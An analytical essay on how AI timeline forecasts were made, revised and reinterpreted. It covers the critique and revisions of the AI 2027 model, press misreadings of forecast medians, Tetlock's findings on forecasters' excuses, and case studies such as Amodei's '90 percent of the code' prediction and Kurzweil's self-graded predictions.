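In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the length its authors thought such an AI would need.

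titotal objected most strongly to the shape of the curve. The authors put a 45% weight on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. Added together, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value.

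If a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten working years, starting this curve from 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes would delay the coder's arrival by only about eight months. That is a serious weakness in a forecast presented as an extrapolation from what AI can do today. titotal also showed that many other curves fit the same data and that the model reproduced past progress badly.

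AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes how correcting mistakes changed the forecast. The authors gave titotal $500 for finding mistakes. A bug in the code that estimated how much AI speeds up AI research had made the median forecast date for a superhuman coder nine months earlier. After the authors addressed all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few they had found themselves, the median for this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

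They kept the superexponential curve. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. They now think 45% was too low, and in the AXRP interview Lifland puts the figure at about 90%. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends upward, which the forecast depends on. Lifland calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape perhaps the biggest limitation of the method.

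titotal offered no rival forecast and advised people not to base life decisions on models like this one. The authors reply that people can't avoid making such decisions. Someone choosing whether to go to law school has to assume something about the next few decades, and a flawed model is better than "vibes" alone. They are right that a published model has an advantage over a hunch, because strangers can find its bugs. But correcting this one moved its median by 27 months, more than either Lifland or Kokotajlo moved his own AGI median in any single revision that year.

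In April 2025 Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than either version of the model gave, because he had allowed for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he judged that 2030 looked more accurate.

### How newspapers found a seven-year delay

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding about three to five years later. A significant part of the difference comes from the new model's assumption that partly automated research speeds up progress less. The original announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025), which survives in a podcast listing, gave the difference as "about 3 years".

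In January 2026 several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Washington Post*, reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his AGI forecast by much more than he had. His median had been 2030 in November and was December 2030 in January. According to AI Futures Project, the newspapers compared 2027, which had been the most likely year, with a new median or with an output of the new model. Some also mistook dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, although the site displayed results for Lifland's assumptions by default.

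| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median with his median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Kokotajlo's mode with his median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |
| The version still in circulation in October 2026 | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The last row comes from *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), which calls both dates Kokotajlo's medians. Neither date was his median, and 2034 is much closer to Lifland's, which was January 2035. The article was also out of date, because both men had moved their forecasts earlier by the time it appeared.

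The website's default dates came from setting every input in the model to its median, so they weren't Lifland's median dates. The two can be very different. Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. If both stages take their median time, the project takes four years. But of the nine equally likely combinations, four take four years or less and five take ten years or more, so the project's median is ten years.

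Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), *AI 2027*, made it easy to mistake 2027 for the authors' median forecast. They named the scenario after the year they thought most likely and called it their "best guess". Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication, but according to Astral Codex Ten, they kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". In November 2025, seven months after publication, they added a notice saying that 2027 was the mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer", but its text still gave no median.

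AI Futures Project concedes that it didn't report its old medians or new modes very prominently. It has since made Kokotajlo's assumptions the website's default. The newspapers could still have avoided the error by asking for the same person's median for the same milestone at both dates.

### The move back in 2026

The authors moved their dates earlier again during 2026. Their clearest series of forecasts is for the Automated Coder, their milestone for automating programming. They expect AGI to come later, so its medians shouldn't be mixed with this series.

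| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | None published | None published | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to several causes. METR had revised its measurements, and three new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That new requirement is a judgment prompted by evidence, not a measurement, and with a doubling every four months it alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. Their medians for AGI also moved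 about a year and a half earlier.

By August, Lifland and colleagues had changed the model again. They now preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 at the time and 20 for an Automated Coder, so uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive 21 months later, in May 2028. If the starting uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, the date would be a year later. METR thinks that study's results were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

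Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons and company revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the three methods were independent, because he chose the inputs for all of them. He also adopted a slower doubling time for the uplift, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions.

The largest revision followed in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large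 by then.

All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AGI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so their medians now fall on both sides of the end of 2027.

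New evidence caused this revision, and a result with a forecast probability under 4% ought to cause a large one. But part of the new forecast comes from running the old model and keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate. Such a surprising result may also mean that the model is wrong, and then the few matching simulations aren't a reliable guide to what happens next. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

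### Forecasting only the fast case

In August the authors also decided that all their forecasts would from then on assume that AI progresses "as fast as is technically feasible". AI Futures Project admits that it had not been clear about this before. Its documents implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, such as government intervention, but the authors hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed the opposite.

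Making a forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown makes it clearer but harder to compare with earlier forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of AGI before 2028 if nobody slows development, and a 25% chance that a deliberate slowdown rules it out. Their overall forecast, which allows for a slowdown, is then 45%. A reader who compared the 60% with an older forecast that allowed for slowdowns would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had changed their mind.

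The new forecasts are also harder to prove wrong. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecasters can reasonably answer that a slowdown voided the forecast, and somebody will have to judge whether progress was as fast as it could have been. The forecasters themselves call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in the November update. Their forecast can still be sincere, but they should say in advance how large a slowdown would void it.

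### How Metaculus's medians moved

Metaculus's questions about AGI don't assume the fast case, so their medians include the chance of a deliberate slowdown. In 2020 Lifland's median on the "weakly general AI" question was 2041. By mid-2025 the crowd's median on that question was early 2027, and it has stayed in 2027 since. The crowd's median on the stricter question moved earlier, to November 2030, between October 2025 and the second half of 2026.

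During 2025, forecasters on the weaker question shifted to later dates, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland. In 2026, forecasters on both questions shifted to earlier dates. The forecasters see the same news and read each other, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. If those on the stricter question had assumed a constant chance of the event each month, the months that passed without it would have pushed their median most of a year later. Instead, the median moved about two and a half years earlier, so their view changed by more than that figure suggests.

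A crowd's median forecast can also move without anyone changing their mind, because different people forecast at different times. A series of forecasts from one named person avoids this particular problem.

### A forecaster who didn't follow

Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic in an article. Less than three weeks after METR's report, he withdrew part of that endorsement in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) and declined to adopt the AI Futures Project's new dates. He gives reasons but no median of his own, so readers can't measure how far he moved.

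Tadepalli argues that faster AI research is evidence about the automation of AI research but doesn't show whether the resulting AIs will soon master everything else. People with long timelines mostly expect the delay to come at that later stage, for example because data from other fields is hard to collect. METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds about that stage.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. Another possible cause is that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the trend in experimental computing power makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli had previously shown that AI could explain the acceleration if it made researchers seven times as fast. He now calculates that, if it did, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers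 than its best AI models, which he finds absurd.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. OpenAI's question compared frontier AI with the older model GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so 1.3x probably understates the total effect. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

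*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, which attacked the case for very short timelines, has a note added in 2026: "It looks like I was wrong!" In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the shift toward earlier dates is right but some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Tadepalli calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric", and Mowshowitz asks what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. Both remarks raise the question of whether people's earlier forecasts were consistent with what they expected to learn. Suppose someone thought there was a 70% chance that METR would find a large acceleration. If it did, they would give a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 60% chance, and if it didn't, 20%. Their forecast before the report should then have been 48%. If they were at 25%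 and jumped to 60%, the report did not justify most of the jump, because they could have made that part of it months earlier.

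## How predictions are reinterpreted after the date has passed

Once a deadline has passed, forecasters can no longer revise the forecast, but they can still argue about what it meant. The psychologist Philip Tetlock heard many such arguments during a study that ran for almost 20 years. He asked experts to rate the likelihood of three outcomes of a political or economic event, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the 2005 book about the study, Collins reports that the experts did barely better than a rule that gives each outcome a one-in-three chance. By the end, those who had thought themselves good at forecasting sounded like "radical skeptics" about its value.

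### Four defences and when they are fair

Some of Tetlock's experts said that only their timing was off. This defense is fair if the delay is short compared with the forecast period and the people relying on the forecast didn't much need the date. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that AI had progressed about as expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That's a small error in a forecast for the end of the decade, but in his best-known forecast Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and a year is at least twice that long.

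Other experts said the event they had predicted almost happened. Collins notes that hardly any of them were as forgiving when someone else's prediction nearly came true. This defence has some merit if both sides accept a measure of how close the event came to happening. At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, the two gold-winning AIs scored exactly the 35 points they needed, so someone who had predicted no gold could fairly say they were almost right.

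Forecasters can fairly blame an outside shock for a missed prediction if they said beforehand that the prediction assumed no such shock. The AI Futures Project, for example, now makes its forecasts on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Forecasters who state no such condition were supposed to allow for wars, recessions and new laws.

The last defence is "I made the right mistake", meaning that it was better to overestimate the danger than to underestimate it. This can justify a precaution, but not an inflated probability. If a disaster would cost $100 million and has a 5% chance of happening, spending $1 million to prevent it is sensible, even if it never happens. A forecaster who believes 5% should say 5% and recommend the spending, instead of saying 60% to get attention. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to forgive this kind of error, but according to Collins, the worse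 forecasters still did worse than the better ones.

A forecast can be reasonable and still be wrong. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes Tetlock and Dan Gardner on Robert Jervis, who concluded that this was true of the US intelligence agencies' belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Jervis also found errors that the analysts could have corrected. Doing so would have made them less certain, but probably wouldn't have changed their conclusion.

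Many of Tetlock's experts also misremembered their forecasts, claiming to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, which makes it hard to learn from a mistake. When a result surprised them, the "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea, changed their minds only about 19% as much as they should have. The more eclectic "foxes" changed theirs 59% as much as they should have. If the evidence called for a drop from 80% to 30%, a typical hedgehog would have stopped at about 70% and a typical fox at about 50%.

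Anyone can check a disputed prediction in four steps:

1. Find the exact words and the sentences around them.
2. List the meanings that a reasonable listener could have taken from them on the day.
3. Judge each meaning against the facts at the deadline.
4. See whether the speaker, or a critic, settled on one meaning only after the result was known.

An interpretation chosen after the date has passed can still be correct, but it deserves less credit, because a prediction with four possible meanings gives its author four chances to be right.

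### "90 percent of the code"

Amodei made the forecast in a public interview on 10 March 2025. He said that "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He was answering a question about jobs, and said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure. As long as programmers were needed for those decisions, he said, AI would make them more productive.

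The latest possible deadline was therefore 10 September 2025, but "the code" could mean several things. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own experience, but he also referred to "the world" and discussed employment, which suggests everyone's code. Three days after the forecast, Fortune (2025) reported it as 90% of "all the code produced", so critics didn't invent the broad meaning after the forecast failed.

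Amodei adopted the narrow meaning after the deadline. Ryan Greenblatt collects the later statements in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). In September, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer, for example under the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East headline *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

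| Possible meaning | Evidence | Verdict on the six-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Estimates of roughly 20–40% | Wrong |
| All code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% in October 2025; more than 80% in May 2026 | Wrong |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025, but hard to measure | Unclear |
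| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% on a minority of teams in October 2025 | Probably right |

The October figures are Greenblatt's estimates, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. The May figure is better evidence because it comes from Anthropic itself, in *When AI builds itself*. Unless "more than 80%" means 90% or more, the company as a whole hadn't reached the predicted level 14 months after the forecast, and it is very unlikely to have reached it in October, when its models were weaker.

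The same document also supports a more favorable view of the forecast. Claude's share of merged code had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Amodei predicted a very large change at his own company, and most of it happened, though it took a little over twice the longest time he allowed. Greenblatt, writing in October, expected Anthropic to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast, which may also have been slightly too early.

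Anthropic's employees sometimes gave higher figures for their own code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written any code by hand in more than two months. Cherny is only one engineer, and he perhaps has the most reason to use the product.

The broad version of the forecast failed badly outside Anthropic. Fortune (2026) calls the forecast largely true of Anthropic but puts AI's share of code at about 20% to 40% in most other businesses. It also misquotes the forecast as "six to nine months" and "up to 90%", which gives Amodei more time and an easier target. When The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade the forecast, the answer began "Grade: F". Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.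 It used industry surveys to judge the broad meaning, so its grade doesn't apply to the narrow one.

*2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. The objection to the measure is fair. Suppose a team's engineers still write 100 lines, and AI adds 900 lines of minor scripts, each worth a tenth as much. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the team's useful output hasn't quite doubled. METR (2026) considers this kind of explanation for the surge in Anthropic's code, along with the possibility that AI uses more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. Anthropic says that its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, and that this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain.

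Amodei predicted who would write the code, not how valuable it would be, and people usually count code in lines. A critic who switches from lines to value after the deadline is reinterpreting the forecast, much as Amodei did when he switched from "the code" to Anthropic's code. The critic had no need to switch in this case, because the forecast had already failed when measured in lines.

Greenblatt also tries to score the forecast. He takes "three to six months" to mean a median of about 4.5 months and a 65% chance of success within six. He had expected the forecast to fail, and thinks he would have outscored Amodei by a little over one bit, which implies he would have given it slightly less than a 30% chance. Both probabilities are reconstructions, and Greenblatt is one of the two people being scored, but the size of the penalty seems about right for a modest miss.

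He is more worried that Amodei didn't admit his prediction was too early. If people believe that Claude already writes nearly all of Anthropic's software, the company gains customers for Claude Code and credibility for its larger forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. But its warnings about AI depend on people trusting what it says about its own models, and admitting "we were at about half, and I was too early" would have done the company very little harm.

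Critics have also exaggerated the forecast. A Fortune photo caption in March 2025 said AI would be writing all code by "this time next year", omitting Amodei's "may". In September, Amodei complained that people considered the forecast false because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. His complaint was fair, because he had said from the start that programmers would still be needed, at least for a time.

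### Radiologists, superintelligence and an intern

In a 2016 remark, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and advised that people stop training them. In the recording, he adds that it might take ten years, but AI Forecast Ledger leaves this out of its quotation.

The AI Forecast Ledger lists Hinton's claim as "Radiologists obsolete", a phrase he did not use, and counts it as failed because the number of radiologists grew. That growth is a test of his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was bad, because an American who started medical school in 2016 would have qualified as a radiologist in about 2025, during a shortage.

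The number of jobs doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than people do. Hinton was partly right about that, for some narrow tasks. In a study published in 2020, a Google program beat six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms, but by 2021 no system could do the same across the whole range of scans.

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is more candid than most such explanations. His 2016 sentence can be read that narrowly, since it compares the performance of deep learning with that of radiologists, but this reading doesn't fit his advice to stop training them. Radiologists also perform procedures and discuss cases with other doctors, so they would still have been needed if AI could only analyse the images.

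Elon Musk's predictions leave less room for reinterpretation. In 2024 he predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* marks this "Mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". In 2019 he had also said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure", but it had none in 2020.

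A forecaster can honestly expect the same event within a year several years in a row, because a constant yearly chance keeps the median equally far away. If the chance is 50% a year, the event would fail to happen three years in a row only one time in eight, so listeners should start to doubt the forecaster, but they couldn't call the forecasts inconsistent. A forecaster who said "for sure" can't use this defence, because certainty leaves no chance that the event will be late.

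In early December 2026, Musk's 2025 forecast of superintelligence had a few weeks left to run, and people could still argue about its definition, "smarter than any human at anything". The sensible reading is better than every person at every task, so one ordinary job that people still do better is enough to refute the forecast. The phrase could also mean better than every person at some task, but Deep Blue arguably met that standard in 1997, and Musk was plainly announcing something new. Musk owns an AI company, and a date one year away can attract investors and staff, while a failed forecast does him little harm if people are already discussing the next one.

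OpenAI's Sam Altman was more careful in October 2025, when he announced an internal goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might fail completely at this. A company can sensibly aim for something it has only a 30% chance of achieving, so a goal shouldn't be read as a forecast. If OpenAI had missed the September 2026 date, it could have pointed to the warning it gave eleven months earlier, which is much better than inventing an excuse afterwards.

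It is hard to decide what counts as an "intern". One meaning is an AI that carries out a well-defined research task chosen by someone else. Anthropic describes its agents doing this in April 2026. Two human researchers had spent about a week on an AI safety problem and closed 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

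A stricter meaning is an AI that a manager would take in place of a human intern for the whole summer, including the work of identifying the problem. OpenAI could reasonably claim success under the first meaning long before it could under the second. It also chose the word "intern", holds most of the evidence and benefits from being on schedule for 2028, so its announcement wouldn't be enough to show that the goal was met. Publishing a list of sample tasks with the goal would have made success easier to judge.

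### Kurzweil's 86%

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009, 2019 and later years. In a 2010 essay, he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009.

| Kurzweil's verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

He adds the first two rows to get a success rate of 86%. "Essentially correct" covers predictions that were a year or two late, so the 86% already includes predictions defended as right but late.

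Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the 2012 review of AI forecasts, asked volunteers from LessWrong to judge the 2009 predictions instead. They could rate each one "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". Their verdicts split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

The volunteers must have disagreed with Kurzweil about many individual predictions, because the treatment of partly true ones can't explain the gap between the two results. He would have scored 78% by counting only the entirely correct predictions and 98% by counting all but the three he called wrong. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the book often describes what people *commonly* do. An author can mark such a prediction correct because the product exists, while someone else marks it wrong because hardly anyone uses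 it. Kurzweil also had a reputation to protect, and a high score makes his dates for human-level AI in 2029 and the "singularity" in 2045 more persuasive.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned their judgments in 2020. More than half of the verdicts were "false". Armstrong had told the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019, so they couldn't give credit for things that looked likely to happen soon. For example, the prediction that people would mostly use computers through gestures and spoken conversation was false in 2019, but it is closer to the truth now that people talk to chatbots. Readers can take that into account when judging whether Kurzweil understands where technology is going, but not when deciding whether to trust his dates.

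Armstrong's volunteers had no stake in Kurzweil's success, but they were readers of a forum about AI and rationality, not a random sample. Few could have been experts on everything from computer displays to the economy. Their verdicts are more trustworthy than Kurzweil's mainly because there were many volunteers and none had written the predictions.

### When sceptics move the target

Sceptics can reinterpret their predictions as well. Critics often complain that sceptics call a task impossible for machines until a machine does it, and then say the task never required intelligence.

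In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he acknowledged to the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't.

This is a legitimate change of mind, because people had learned something about chess. It would have been unfair to insist that Deep Blue was generally intelligent just because Hofstadter had once expected such a program to be. But his original speculation was still wrong, and he said so. A sceptic who lowers the importance of a task but forgets to record the failed prediction can make every AI success look minor and appear never to have been wrong.

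In her compilation *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor marked one of her own predictions false, although its wording was vague enough for her to avoid doing so. In 2023 she had given an AI a puzzle about writing a 20-word sequence with certain repetitions. She said that she wouldn't be surprised if AI solved that exact puzzle by 2025, but that "something nearby that's easy for humans" would probably remain unsolved. She could have kept looking until she found a puzzle that the latest model still failed, but instead she wrote that she had underestimated progress.

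Gary Marcus's dismissal of a forecast by Eric Schmidt is harder to judge, because neither man gave a precise test. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Schmidt said that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would likely emerge "in the next one year", and world-class programmers within one or two. Marcus called the mathematics forecast "pure fantasy". Todd dates Schmidt's forecast to July 2025, so the one-year period ended in July 2026.

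By then several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that month's Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents were proving open conjectures. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. If a world-class mathematician is someone who proves what the best human mathematicians have failed to prove, Schmidt was right or about two months early. Todd credits him as one of the few people who foresaw AI solving such problems, which makes the forecast sound a little more exact than it was, because the recorded version doesn't mention a Millennium Prize problem.

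Marcus could reply that a mathematician also chooses which problems are worth solving and explains the answers, and that people were still coordinating OpenAI's agents. Schmidt did say "mathematicians" and not "proofs", so Marcus could have read the forecast this way in 2025. The reply would carry more weight if he had set out that reading then than if he adopted it after the proof. Even so, it wouldn't justify "pure fantasy", which means that a sensible person can ignore the forecast, not that it will come true a year late or with a few skills missing. Anyone who ignored this forecast would have been badly surprised.

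Both men benefit from their own side of the argument, since Schmidt invests in AI companies and Marcus is well known for criticizing them. Marcus has also made better forecasts than this one. He predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks that as correct. That forecast was better partly because it gave a number and a date.

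### A forecast that only seemed to have failed

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. They came in five pairs, each with an easier task she thought about 80% likely and a harder one she thought about 20% likely. The harder mathematics task was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish.

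By the summer, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. Cotra said on X that AI had clearly done what she had thought it probably wouldn't. Several people objected that the agents could find the proofs but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper on their own. When she reviewed all ten predictions in August, she called this one ambiguous, though she felt AI had beaten it "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

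Cotra's score depends on which reading is used, because a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Her wording favours the objectors, because "write a paper" includes the writing. Her preferred reading would give her the worse score, which makes it easier to believe that it was what she meant. But she also has some stake in that reading, because she thinks the world is unprepared for rapid AI progress, and a year in which AI beats her forecasts supports that view.

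She was less strict about one of the easier tasks, playing a video game like Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Anthropic's Fable model finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, which she thought was probably close to a child's time. She then argued that the fairest comparison was the amount of computation each had used, and that the AI needed much less than a child's brain does. But in January she had written that, in unclear cases, she would compare the AI's running cost with what a person would charge for the same task. Switching to computation probably doesn't change the verdict.

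The wording of another prediction also differs between copies. In the January version, the harder gaming task was to win at *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player. In the August version, the comparison is with a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", an easier standard that AI still hadn't met.

Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster overall than she had expected. She scored the milestones five months early, so the estimate has the usual bias toward early successes. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

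Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the scoring, and they gave different answers on whether an AI could organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable's answer was that one probably had, though nobody had documented it. Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer but marked the prediction "unclear", because an AI might manage the party if someone put more effort into the setup and spent more on running the AI than a birthday party is worth.
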